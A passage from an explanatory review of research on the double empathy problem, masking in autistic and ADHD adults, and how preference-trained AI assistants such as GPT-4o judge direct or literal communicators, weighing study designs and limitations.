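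Crompton and colleagues suggest that differences in age, gender and ethnicity may have obscured the effect of autism, or that the autistic participants, who were younger than those in the 2020 study, may have masked more. They also note that one-way retelling is simpler than real conversation. These explanations are possible, but they did not measure masking, and a larger and more varied sample should normally count for more than a small one.

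Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, had chains of people pass on how to twist a puzzle toy into a dog shape. Half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person, and again the mixed chains did no worse. The participants were probably the same people as in the story experiment, because their numbers, ages and recruitment sites match closely. The study therefore adds a second task but not an independent sample.

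These experiments count against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at communicating, but they are less informative about the difficulties that lead people to ask an assistant for help. The 2020 story had no inherently social content, and nobody in a chain had to guess what a vague message from a manager meant.

### Whether autistic people get on better together

Rapport, the feeling of getting on with someone, may matter more to users than accurate retelling. In these studies, the rapport score was the sum of five ratings out of 100, for ease, enjoyment, success, friendliness and lack of awkwardness.

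In the 2020 chains, rapport was lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic ones. Between mixed and autistic chains, there was moderate evidence of a difference when people rated whoever had told them the story, and none when they rated the person they told it to. In the 2025 chains, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. According to the paper's discussion, people preferred learning from someone of their own kind. However, listeners' ratings in autistic and mixed chains differed by less than two points out of 500.

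Foster, Ackerman and colleagues found more support for the mismatch view in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (2025). They put 143 adults into 36 groups, nearly all of four people, who chatted for three minutes and then spent five minutes building a Jenga tower. Total rapport did not differ significantly between the types of group, but the all-autistic groups found the task more enjoyable and friendlier than the mixed groups did. Autistic people's ratings of ease and enjoyment fell as the number of non-autistic people in their group rose.

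Non-autistic people's rapport ratings hardly changed, even when they were the only non-autistic person in the group, although Foster and colleagues had predicted that anyone in the minority would feel less rapport. The ratings are consistent with two explanations. Non-autistic people may be comfortable with autistic people once they do something together, or they may not notice when an autistic partner is uncomfortable, which would itself be a failure of empathy.

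Autistic and non-autistic people may also show rapport differently. *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a 2025 review, reports that mutual gaze and listening signals such as "uh-huh" were associated with higher rapport in non-autistic pairs but lower rapport in autistic pairs. Advice to make eye contact and nod may therefore help with a neurotypical manager but be useless or counterproductive with an autistic friend.

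There is reasonable evidence that many autistic people prefer autistic company. *Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads* notes that they often have this preference even though they rate other autistic people as more awkward. The evidence that they communicate more accurately with each other is now weak, because the larger test did not replicate the finding.

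### Difficulties that remain with any partner

The evidence is against some advocates' stronger claim that all autistic social difficulty comes from living among non-autistic people, but it doesn't support the theory of mind-blindness either.

Efthimiou, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic status influences rapport and communicative behaviours in dyadic interactions*, recorded five-minute conversations between 54 pairs of strangers. Autistic participants reported lower rapport whether or not their partner was autistic, so a mismatch with the partner cannot explain the difference. Nor did differences in smiling, laughter, listening signals or movement. But low rapport is not the same as low skill, and someone with a long history of rejection may expect a conversation to go badly.

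Milton also mentioned research by Sasson in which autistic people overestimated how favourably others saw them. That could reflect difficulty reading people, which would help explain why an employee might be surprised by the manager's message. Or other people may hide their dislike, which would mislead anyone.

The chain and rapport studies also leave out many of the people with the greatest difficulties. Their participants spoke fluently and had average IQs well above 100, and the studies excluded anyone diagnosed with social anxiety. These results don't show that a non-speaking person, or someone with an intellectual disability, struggles only because of other people's attitudes.

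### What changes when observers know the diagnosis

If observers cause part of the problem, telling them about a person's diagnosis might reduce it. Rum and colleagues, including Baron-Cohen, tested this in three experiments with non-autistic people. All participants watched the same video, under two minutes long, in which a 35-year-old autistic man talked about a relationship that had ended. He recorded two introductions and mentioned that he was autistic in only one.

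Viewers estimated how strongly he had felt each of 12 emotions, and the researchers compared their answers with his own. Viewers also rated, from 0 to 8, how much they would like to meet him. The researchers also asked the second and third groups about working with him. In each cell below, the first figure is for viewers who knew he was autistic.

| Viewers | Accuracy about his emotions, out of 100 | Wish to meet him | Wish to work with him |
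|---|---|---|---|
| 99 social science and humanities students | 60.0 / 57.8 | 4.74 / 3.33 | – |
| 96 science, technology and mathematics students | 61.4 / 58.4 | 2.94 / 2.61 | 5.02 / 3.48 |
| 76 working adults | 61.7 / 56.0 | 3.82 / 2.77 | 4.95 / 3.41 |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for the first and third groups and borderline for the second. Willingness to work with him rose clearly in both groups that answered the question. The wish to meet him rose significantly only among the social science and humanities students.

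Viewers' ratings of interest may partly reflect a wish to appear fair-minded. Accuracy is harder to fake, but the study had only one storyteller. If hearing "autistic" leads viewers to assume that a man is sadder or more stressed, and this man was, their scores could improve even if they understood him no better. Rum and colleagues call for tests with more storytellers and live conversations.

In the 2025 chains, listeners who knew the diagnostic make-up of their chain rated rapport about 20 points higher (out of 500) than those who didn't. This average difference includes chains with no autistic members, so it doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing autism.

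These results suggest that disclosure can soften a stranger's judgement. They don't show that it would soften the manager's, since the man in the video had no history with his viewers and hadn't embarrassed any of them.

### The dispute over the theory

In the main critique, *The double empathy problem*, Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024) argue that the theory has a weak "derivation chain", meaning the steps from a theory to defined concepts, then to measures and predictions, and finally to data. They think the first step already fails because researchers use "double empathy" to mean several different things.

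In The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?*, the critics define empathy as feeling what another person feels, which differs from working out what that person thinks. They say the theory confuses the two, and that many researchers who say they study double empathy don't measure empathy. They add that other studies cited for the theory weren't designed to test it, and that much of the evidence is self-reported. They also object that researchers have neglected other differences between people, such as gender.

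The chain experiments illustrate the complaint well, because remembering details about a bear is not empathy, and a mixed chain might do badly because of nerves, simplification or poor memory. It is also unclear what result would count against the theory. Supporters took the drop in the 2020 mixed chains as evidence for it, but when the drop did not recur, masking became a possible explanation for its absence. If the theory can accommodate either result, it needs more precise predictions.

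*In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* (Bollen and van Grunsven, 2025) replies that the critics apply a double standard, because research on an empathy deficit in autism has the same faults. A review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research. Some questionnaires count typical behaviour as a sign of empathy, so using them to show that autistic people have less empathy is circular. This is a fair objection to going back to the deficit account, but it doesn't make Milton's theory any more precise.

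They also argue that autistic people's own accounts are evidence, and that empathy may be too complex to reduce to numbers. Such accounts can show that some autistic people understand each other easily, but not how common this is or whether it is more common than among non-autistic people. When autistic people do misunderstand each other, Bollen and van Grunsven suggest that masking and habits learned from the majority may be responsible. That may be true, but it again makes the theory harder to test.

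Their last argument is ethical. The idea that autistic people lack empathy has encouraged others to see them as less than fully human and to disbelieve them when they object. That harm is a strong reason to demand good evidence before calling anyone deficient, but it isn't evidence that the rival theory is true.

According to Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, Milton answered that the idea came from sociological theory rather than psychological science, and that it does need refining.

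The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Bollen and van Grunsven note that the critics accept that non-autistic people struggle to empathise with autistic people. Livingston and colleagues caution against applying the research for now. That warning applies most to services that assume autistic people always understand each other. Tools such as NeuroBridge, which teach neurotypical people to communicate more clearly, rely mainly on the claim that both sides accept.

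### ADHD

Milton's definition covers any two people who see the world very differently, so in principle it could include a person with ADHD and a neurotypical manager. But most of the evidence is about autism. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* recommends caution in extending the definition, since some neurodivergent people may need more immediacy, structure or feedback from others.

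The chain and rapport studies grouped people only by whether they were autistic, and their exclusion criteria don't mention ADHD. Some participants in every group, including the "non-autistic" ones, may therefore have had ADHD.

When an employee with ADHD interrupts on impulse, the manager may misread it as disrespect. The employee may have understood the manager, so the misunderstanding need not be mutual.

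### Why the cause does not settle who should adapt

Even a full explanation of the friction wouldn't settle who should change. Someone who moves to France and can't follow the neighbours has no deficit, yet most people would expect them to learn some French. Someone with hearing loss does have an impairment, and considerate colleagues still face them when speaking. In both cases, who should change depends on what each person can change, how hard that would be, and how much is at stake for them.

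Given this evidence, an assistant can reasonably suggest to the employee that the manager may have mistaken a helpful correction for arrogance, because non-autistic people make this kind of mistake. The evidence doesn't justify telling the employee that they lack empathy, or promising that an autistic manager would have understood.

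## Does masking damage mental health?

How far an employee should adapt to a manager depends partly on how much adapting harms the employee. Many studies find that autistic people who mask more are also more depressed and anxious. Opponents of coaching often say that masking makes people ill, but very few of these studies can show whether the masking came first.

### How researchers measure masking

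In 2017, Laura Hull and colleagues asked 92 autistic adults open-ended survey questions about masking, which most researchers call camouflaging. According to Alaghband-rad, Hajikarim-Hamedani and Motamed (2023), in *Camouflage and masking behavior in adult autism*, people said they masked to fit in and make connections. Masking exhausted them and made them anxious in the short term. Over time, it affected their mental health, view of themselves and access to care, since services can easily overlook someone who hides their difficulties well.

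Hull's team drew on such accounts to build the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q), which most later studies use. People rate 25 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 25 to 175. *Development and Validation of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q)* sorts the statements into three subscales. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* (Hull, Levy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from each.

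| Subscale | What it covers | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Working around social difficulties | Learning social skills from films and television and trying to use them |
| Masking | Presenting a less autistic persona | Monitoring one's face and body so as to look interested |
| Assimilation | Fitting into uncomfortable social situations | Having to force oneself to interact with people |

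The total score is the closest match to masking in the ordinary sense. The subscale of that name is narrower.

A socially anxious person who isn't autistic could also say they have to force themselves to talk to people. If the CAT-Q partly measures social anxiety, then some of the correlation between CAT-Q scores and anxiety comes from measuring anxiety twice. To check for this overlap, McKinnon, Bougoure and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the construct validity of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire*, had 308 autistic adults fill in the CAT-Q along with questionnaires on social anxiety, fear of negative judgement and autistic social traits. They used factor analysis, which groups together items that people tend to answer alike.

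*The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reports that the CAT-Q items and the social anxiety items mostly fell into separate groups. But three social anxiety items grouped with the eight assimilation items, and one item from the masking subscale grouped with the social anxiety items. So the CAT-Q measures something besides social anxiety, but the overlap is greatest in assimilation, the subscale that usually has the strongest link with poor mental health. Five of the eight assimilation items ask about inner states, and half concern feeling unable to be oneself. Depression may well change how a person answers those items, regardless of how they behave around other people.

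*Camouflaging and autism* (Arnold, Bitsika and Sharpley, 2026), a review of 389 studies, describes further problems with the CAT-Q. Its scores correlate only weakly with the other main measure, the gap between people's self-reported autistic traits and the traits an observer sees. The CAT-Q may measure how hard people try to mask, and the gap may measure how well they succeed. The CAT-Q's masking subscale also omits hiding sensory overload and suppressing stimming, though autistic people often describe both.

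Arnold and colleagues also doubt that "compensation" is masking. Most children learn social skills by rehearsing and copying others, and many autistic people may simply be learning them for longer. This matters for coaching because a scale that counts learning as masking will make almost any social lesson look risky.

### How strong the link is

*Experiences of Autism Acceptance and Mental Health in Autistic Adults* (Cage, Di Monaco and Newell, 2017) provided some of the earliest evidence. It asked 111 autistic adults how accepted they felt and measured their depression, anxiety and stress. The survey didn't ask about masking, but 27 people brought it up in a free-text box. Those 27 were more depressed than the rest by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.56), but not significantly more anxious or stressed.

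Many of the others probably masked too but didn't mention it, so the comparison is rough. The pattern also failed to hold when Cage and another researcher later gave the CAT-Q to 262 autistic adults. Alaghband-rad and colleagues report that masking in that study was associated with anxiety and stress but not with depression.

Hull and colleagues surveyed 305 autistic adults and allowed for age and autistic traits, since people with more traits tend to mask more and feel worse. Masking still predicted generalised anxiety, social anxiety and depression, but it explained only about 4% more of the variation in each kind of anxiety and 1% more in depression. By their figures, someone who scored 25 points higher on the CAT-Q would score about 2 points higher on a 0-to-21 anxiety scale.

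*The Relationship Between Camouflaging and Lifetime Depression*, a study of 65 autistic adults, reports a link between masking and depression in both men and women, with no difference between the sexes. An earlier study of 60 autistic adults had found the link only in men.

The research on suicidality is harder to apply to autistic adults, because much of it sampled students or women with autistic traits rather than people with a diagnosis. In *Is Camouflaging Autistic Traits Associated with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviours?*, Cassidy and colleagues surveyed 160 British undergraduates. Those who masked more were more likely to feel that they didn't belong and to have had suicidal thoughts or behaviour at some point. In a study of 156 women that Alaghband-rad and colleagues also summarise, masking predicted distress and trouble with daily functioning, but was related to suicidality only among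 women who masked a great deal. Both studies are reasons to take a user's distress seriously, but they don't show that masking caused it, since someone who already feels they don't belong has an obvious motive to mask.

Hodge and Meltzoff's June 2026 review covers 48 studies. Masking was linked to depression in 20 of 24 studies, to anxiety in 18 of 21 and to stress in 8 of 9, and the links were mostly small to moderate. It was also linked to burnout in all four studies that looked at it, but some researchers define autistic burnout partly as fatigue from masking, so that link is to some extent true by definition.

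A few of the studies also tested non-autistic people, and the link between masking and poor mental health was usually at least as strong in them. This suggests that any harm is not specific to hiding autism, and that feeling unable to be oneself may be bad for anyone.

### Whether the link holds for everyone

Averages may also hide large differences between people. Van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between camouflaging and mental health*, gave 352 autistic adults in the Netherlands the CAT-Q and a checklist of psychological symptoms. The two scores correlated moderately (r = 0.45). Among the 161 participants the researchers also interviewed, masking correlated with the number of current psychiatric conditions (r = 0.30).

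The team then used an algorithm to split the sample wherever the link between masking and symptoms changed. The five resulting groups differed in how much distress, irritability and other negative emotion people reported. The link was strong (r = 0.51) in only one group, about 10% of the sample, and weak or absent in the other four.

The link between masking and symptoms probably varies from person to person, but the claim that masking matters for only one autistic adult in ten goes beyond the data. Negative emotion correlated with the symptom score at 0.80, so the algorithm was more or less sorting people by how unwell they were. Among people who are about equally unwell, symptom scores vary little, so their correlation with masking will shrink even if masking affects everyone in the same way. When the researchers left negative emotion out, the algorithm split the sample by autistic traits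 instead, and the link was stronger among the 62 people who reported the most traits.

### Which comes first

All these studies measured masking and mental health at about the same time. Masking may wear people down, but anxious people may also mask more, or something else may cause both.

Rejection is a good candidate for a common cause of masking and depression. In Cage and colleagues' survey, people who felt less accepted by others were more depressed (r = −0.50), and those who mentioned masking were less likely to have felt accepted in the past week. If stigma causes masking, as Pearson and Rose argue, it could also cause depression directly.

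Autistic people's own accounts don't establish whether masking or poor mental health comes first. Some of the teenagers and adults in Hodge and Meltzoff's review said that masking made them anxious or low. Others masked because they were already anxious or because classmates had bullied them, and some described a loop in which hiding anxiety made them more anxious. In one study, women diagnosed late attributed their exhaustion to masking but their other mental health problems to their social difficulties.

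van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, tested both directions by following people over time. They gave 332 autistic adults, aged 30 to 84, the CAT-Q and the symptom checklist, then repeated both about two years later. They registered their analysis in advance and allowed for age, sex and autistic traits.

| Question | Result after about two years |
|---|---|
| Did masking predict a change in overall difficulties? | Yes, but in the unexpected direction: difficulties fell among people who masked a lot and rose among those who masked little |
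| Did masking predict a change in anxiety or depression? | No |
| Did assimilation predict a change in overall difficulties, anxiety or depression? | No |
| Did overall difficulties, anxiety or depression predict a change in masking? | No |
| Did overall difficulties predict a change in assimilation? | Slightly, with a fall among people who had more difficulties, but not after allowing for starting levels |

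The unexpected result is small. Based on the study's coefficients, someone whose masking was one standard deviation above average would score about 9 points lower after two years on a checklist that runs from 90 to 450, and someone one standard deviation below average would score about 3 points higher. The study's checks give conflicting results on whether the effect is worth including in the model.

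The study is also weak evidence that masking helps. People who masked a lot began with more difficulties, and people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average next time anyway (regression to the mean). When the researchers adjusted for starting levels, the effect shrank by about a third. They accept that regression to the mean could explain the effect, but also suggest that masking may spare people some hostile reactions.

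The study also doesn't show that masking is harmless. Average scores barely changed, with masking falling from 98.6 to 97.4, so there was little change to predict. Participants were on average 44 when they were diagnosed, and many had probably masked for decades before the study began. If the harm from masking occurs in adolescence, a study of people over 30 would miss it. The second round also took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people saw others less and had fewer occasions to mask.

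The team measured people only twice, so it couldn't test whether those who start to mask more go on to feel worse, which is what an adviser would most like to know. Still, if heavy masking in middle age steadily did serious damage to mental health, the people who masked most should have done worse than the others over those two years. They didn't, which is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, at least for verbal adults in middle age and beyond.

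### Masking and stress over a single day

A phone diary can record effects too brief for a two-year follow-up to detect. For *Masking, social context and perceived stress in autistic adults* (2025), Scheeren, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had 87 autistic adults in the Netherlands use an app that prompted them two to four times a day for 28 days. Each time, they reported how stressed they had felt over the past four hours, who they had been with, and whether they could completely be themselves. The researchers counted "no" to the last question as a high degree of masking.

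On a scale from 0 to 100, masking averaged 16 when people were alone and 36 when they were with others. Among those who spent some of the time with only autistic people, masking averaged 20 during those periods and 40 in non-autistic or mixed company.

People felt more stressed during periods when they masked more, and those who masked more overall were more stressed overall. But masking more than usual in one period did not predict a person's stress four hours later, after adjusting for how much they were masking by then.

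One explanation is that the strain of a single episode passes within hours. Another is that a bad situation causes both the masking and the stress. For example, a meeting with an irritated manager might leave an employee both tense and guarded. The app may also have hidden a delayed effect by suggesting ways to calm down to users who reported a lot of stress. And a four-hour gap is too short to reveal harm that builds up over years.

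The measure is another weakness. Scheeren and colleagues acknowledge that people who can't be themselves might be hiding a bad mood or their sexuality. People also scored above zero when alone, with nobody to mask for, so the question must measure something besides masking.

The diary study and the 2023 study also conflict on who is most at risk. Scheeren and colleagues found that stress rose most steeply with average masking among people with *fewer* autistic traits. They suggest that such people mask so convincingly that nobody notices when they need support. That may be right, but an assistant can't yet reliably guess from a user's traits whether masking will hurt them.

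Hodge and Meltzoff cite the diary study and the two-year follow-up as the first evidence over time, and conclude that so far masking does not predict an increase in mental health difficulties. They still advise caution about interventions that encourage masking, because masking correlates with these difficulties and so many autistic people say it harms them. That is a reasonable precaution, but their review is not proof of harm.

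### What people gain from masking

Studies of masking mostly measure harm, and Scheeren and colleagues say they did not look at benefits. When researchers let people describe masking in their own words, people regularly mention benefits, such as getting through education, keeping a job, making friends and avoiding bullying. Some enjoy doing it well and come away more confident. One study in Hodge and Meltzoff's review suggests that depression has more to do with how people feel about their masking than with the masking itself.

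Others find that masking has drawbacks and do it anyway. An autistic adviser to the 2025 follow-up was open about the diagnosis for a few years, then stopped telling people. The adviser weighs the choice every day and considers the drawbacks serious, but concludes that "this balancing act gives me enough."

These accounts complicate any comparison between people who mask a lot and people who mask little. Some people who mask little may have kind colleagues and no need to mask. The employee in the meeting case doesn't have a tolerant manager and can only choose whether to mask in front of this one, and no published correlation estimates what would happen to them if they stopped.

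### Masking in adults with ADHD

Nearly all of this research concerns autistic people. *A narrative review of stigma and masking in ADHD* found only a few studies that focused mainly on masking in adults with ADHD. In one, participants agreed on average that they had to mask their personality at school, at work and at home.

In another study, 105 adults with ADHD, 105 autistic adults and 105 neurotypical adults completed the CAT-Q. The ADHD group masked more than the neurotypical group, mainly because they scored higher on assimilation. The two groups did not differ on the compensation or masking subscales. The ADHD group masked less overall than the autistic group and scored lower on compensation and assimilation.

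Adults with ADHD may mask less than autistic adults, or they may hide different things from those the CAT-Q measures, since Hull's team designed it around autistic traits. A person with ADHD might clench their hands under the table to keep still, or arrive an hour early because they are terrified of being late. In the same study, autistic traits predicted CAT-Q scores and ADHD traits did not, as we would expect if the questionnaire misses much of what people with ADHD conceal.

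These scores don't show whether masking harms adults with ADHD. Hodge and Meltzoff's review doesn't either, because it included only studies with autistic participants. An assistant that warns a user with ADHD that masking causes depression is applying a claim from autism research that is still unproven even for autistic people.

### From lifelong masking to one reworded email

A CAT-Q score sums up how someone generally behaves around other people, often after decades of practice. The employee is asking an assistant to soften one note to the manager, which is a much smaller change, and none of these studies measured it.

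Masking in writing with an assistant's help might be less harmful than masking in person, even when repeated. Exhaustion is the most common complaint about masking in Hodge and Meltzoff's review, and people attribute it to constantly watching themselves and everyone else. People can revise a written message before sending it, and the assistant does much of the checking. An employee who would otherwise spend the evening rewriting three sentences might finish in a minute.

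But people tend to do something more often when it gets easier. Suppose an assistant cuts the effort of softening a message to a tenth. If the employee used to soften one message in twenty and now softens all of them, the total effort doubles. Some users already describe AI rewriting as masking, and those who can no longer write an email without it may now put more total effort into masking than they did before.

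People also report harms from masking that have little to do with effort. Some feel that nobody knows their real self, or worry that others will find out they are autistic. Some don't get help because they seem to be coping. A tool that makes masking effortless might make all of these harms worse. After months of smooth emails, the manager may expect the employee to communicate just as smoothly in the next meeting, and be less forgiving if they don't.

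The kind of advice may matter as well. Hodge and Meltzoff suggest that social skills programmes should be most wary of encouraging assimilation, and that compensation and the narrower kind of masking may be less of a problem. Borrowing a sentence from an assistant looks most like compensation, which includes preparing scripts in advance, so it may be less of a concern. However, the difference between the subscales may only reflect how the assimilation items are worded, and the review did not test it statistically.

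It is safer to distinguish between rewording a message and hiding a trait. An employee who follows the advice "Keep a pleasant face and look interested" is doing almost exactly what one item on the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q) describes. If the research on masking justifies caution about any AI advice, it justifies caution about advice like this.

The claim that coaching increases masking also needs evidence. One study in the review found no difference in masking between autistic people who had received applied behaviour analysis and people who had not. The comparison is weak, though, because the two groups may have differed to begin with.

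Settling the question would take a trial. Researchers could recruit autistic adults and adults with ADHD who already use an assistant for messages, and randomly give them either a version that softens blunt drafts by default or one that keeps the user's tone and points out possible problems. Over six months or more, the researchers would count how many messages people reworded and ask how tiring the rewording was. They would also need to track masking away from the screen, mental health, and benefits such as fewer conflicts at work.

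The Noora trial can't show whether masking damages mental health because it did not measure masking, and the larger trial now under way has a different main outcome.

In the meantime, an assistant has no good reason to attach a health warning to the employee's softened note. Hull and colleagues suggest that when an autistic person wants help with masking, it may be useful to introduce particular strategies and monitor how each affects their mental health. If the employee came back every day to have messages softened, an assistant could do a modest version of this by asking whether the rewording was making work easier or had become an extra burden.

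## Whose communication style do assistants correct by default?

An employee who asks an assistant to soften a note knows they asked, but an assistant may also soften a draft without being asked, or decide that the blunt person in a disagreement is at fault. The most direct experiment on this used an OpenAI model from May 2024 and found a strong tendency to fault direct and literal speakers, though not all of that tendency is clearly bias.

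### How majority norms could get into a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Neurotypical people probably wrote most of that text, and the workplace advice in it probably favours tact toward managers. A model trained on it will tend to repeat that advice.

Developers then train the model on people's preferences. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B, where r is the score:

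$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Finally, developers adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from the original model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this step:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{original}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\beta r(\text{answer})}$$

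The number β sets how much the scores count against the original model's habits.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a blunt or a soft version of an email, and 70% of raters prefer the soft one. If β is 1, the adjusted model writes the soft version 70% of the time. If β is 5, it does so about 99% of the time, so users would almost never see the blunt version that 30% of raters preferred.

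Majority norms could enter the second formula through the original model's habits or the raters' scores. Researchers have evidence about both, but very little of it concerns autism or ADHD.

### The evidence about training

*Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, a review, summarises a 2024 study in which Brandsen and colleagues tested 11 language models and found mostly negative associations with terms for neurodivergence, including autism and ADHD. *You must not fool yourself* adds that this kind of bias persists even for traits one might expect to be viewed positively, such as honesty and directness. The models were mostly small and are now old. A negative association with the word "autism" is also different from a bias against blunt sentences whose writer never mentioned a diagnosis.

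What a model learns from text can persist through later training. Christian and colleagues built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma language models, using the same preference data. Given a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based reward models tended to favor words like "freedom", while the Gemma-based ones tended to favor words like "love".

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar for politeness. They had models choose what to tell someone who had, for example, baked a bad cake, and used the choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. These weights seemed to depend more on the base model than on the preference data or training method. If that holds for larger models, hiring more autistic raters would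 help less than one might hope.

Raters' preferences can still disadvantage a minority. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often scored text in African American Language below matching text in White Mainstream English. The models also predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for the African American Language texts. Reward models could have the same problems with direct or literal writing, but this is only an analogy. Elle compared seven reward models with survey answers from many groups and found that the models consistently matched some groups' opinions better than others'. The surveys recorded traits such as age, income and religion but not whether anyone was autistic, so they can't show how well the models matched autistic people's opinions.

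Some evidence supports the idea that preference training rewards softness. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025), people and models wrote feedback on performances of varying quality, and human judges preferred the models' feedback in 66% of trials. In a multiple-choice version, people whose only goal was to inform often called a poor performance bad, while models sometimes used gentler wording. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to be "helpful and harmless" may explain this, but they didn't test it.

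Other results don't fit this idea well. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as judges of other models' answers, and several rated cold, formal wording above warm wording. The judges also tended to favour answers that put less weight on respect for authority, which would be surprising if training had taught them that employees should defer to managers. Some of a model's habits also may not reflect majority taste. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on known quirks, such as favouring long answers, and found that the models disagreed with most human judges in 39.4% of comparisons.

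It is well established that training can build in values and penalise a minority's way of writing, but only a reasonable guess that it has taught assistants to correct autistic people's directness. A good test would be to train two copies of one model, one on autistic raters' preferences and one on non-autistic raters', and compare their advice about a case like the meeting.

### An audit of 300 short dialogues

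Without knowing how a bias got in, researchers can still measure what comes out. Haroon, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication*, had GPT-4o write 300 two-message dialogues, in which the second speaker always replied in a direct or literal way. An autistic co-author and two autistic advisers then reviewed and revised them. There were 100 dialogues of each of three kinds:

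- **Indirect requests.** One person asks, "Did you check if there are any tickets left?" The other replies, "Yes, I checked."
- **Figures of speech.** One person says, "His words cut like a knife." The other asks, "Is anyone bleeding?"
- **Bluntness.** One person is thinking of taking up photography. The other replies, "Your painting phase didn't last. Don't get your hopes up."

The researchers gave each dialogue back to GPT-4o and asked it, as a "communication expert", which person needed to improve their communication, if any. It could pick either speaker, both or neither, and had to explain its choice. They used four versions of the prompt: one with no further context, one with the information that one speaker was autistic, one with an instruction to take a "neurodiversity-informed stance", and one with both. This produced 1,200 verdicts.

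| Added to the prompt | Indirect requests | Figures of speech | Bluntness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| One speaker is autistic | 46% | 44% | 70% |
| Take a neurodiversity-informed stance | 37% | 9% | 60% |
| Both | 12% | 1% | 53% |

*Share of verdicts that only the direct or literal speaker needed to improve.*

Nearly all the other verdicts were "neither". GPT-4o hardly ever blamed the first speaker or chose "both".

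### Whether the verdicts show bias

Haroon and colleagues read these results as bias against autistic communication. How well that reading holds up depends on the kind of dialogue.

The case against these corrections is weakest for bluntness. Telling someone who wants to take up photography not to get their hopes up could hurt anyone, including an autistic person, so a model's suggestion that the speaker be kinder may be right. GPT-4o also did not flag every blunt reply. It flagged nothing when someone answered an invitation to the beach by saying they didn't enjoy sand and the ocean, but it did flag a reply telling someone who hoped to learn chess that it was slow and that most people lose interest fast. Many people would also distinguish declining an invitation from disparaging another person's plans.

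The figures of speech are harder to judge. The person who asks whether anyone is bleeding has misunderstood, and pointing that out is accurate. But GPT-4o sometimes accused the literal speaker of sarcasm or of deliberately ignoring the meaning. In another dialogue, someone remarks that a woman has a sharp tongue, and the reply asks whether she should be careful not to cut herself. GPT-4o treated this as a joke, called it witty and found no fault with either speaker, so it apparently criticized puns less than honest misunderstandings.

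The indirect requests are the strongest evidence of bias. When someone asks "Did you check?" about tickets, "Yes, I checked" is a true answer but not a very useful one, and many people would have added whether tickets were available. But the first speaker could have avoided the problem by asking that directly. GPT-4o blamed the first speaker in at most 2% of these dialogues under any prompt, and in some explanations it called the reply technically correct but unhelpful. Even if the literal speaker deserves some of the blame, it is odd that GPT-4o so rarely blamed the other speaker.

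The design leaves a few doubts. The direct speaker always spoke second, so a tendency to fault whoever replies would also raise the figures. Having the direct speaker open the conversation would have tested this. The question also invites the model to find fault, since a communication expert is expected to suggest improvements. And the researchers didn't ask people the same question. If most autistic judges also picked the literal speaker in the ticket dialogue, the 69% would look much less like bias.

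The dialogues also leave out rank and audience, which matter a great deal in the meeting case. The employee's correction was about shared work, the kind of subject on which GPT-4o tolerated more bluntness, but the employee was correcting a manager in front of the team. The dialogues also don't cover interrupting, going off topic or leaving messages unanswered, so they provide little evidence of how an assistant would judge many people with ADHD.

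### What mentioning autism changed

Adding context reduced the blame in all three kinds of dialogue, but unevenly. For bluntness, mentioning autism alone lowered the figure from 77% to 70%, and the change in verdicts was not statistically significant. For figures of speech, the instruction to take a neurodiversity-informed stance reduced blame far more than mentioning autism did.

The prompt didn't say which speaker was autistic, and GPT-4o used the information inconsistently. Sometimes it guessed that the literal speaker was autistic and treated the literalness as that person's difficulty. At other times it supposed that the first speaker might be autistic and criticised the reply for being too vague or discouraging for an autistic person. The neurodiversity instruction could backfire similarly. In one explanation, GPT-4o acknowledged that people process language differently but concluded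 that the literal speaker should work on understanding figures of speech.

With both additions, GPT-4o almost always answered "neither" for figures of speech. Haroon and colleagues see this as a more balanced stance, and it is kinder. But telling a model to be neurodiversity-informed comes close to telling it which answer the questioner wants, so the drop to 1% may reflect instruction-following more than understanding. "Neither" is also unhelpful when a conversation has plainly gone wrong. If autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, as Milton argues, the natural answer to the knife dialogue is that both could do something differently, but GPT-4o never gave that answer for a figure of speech.

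### Married couples in conflict

In a second experiment, Haroon and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 arguments between spouses, each with one spouse clearly at fault. They then asked it to choose one spouse to be autistic, rewrite the argument accordingly and explain the choice.

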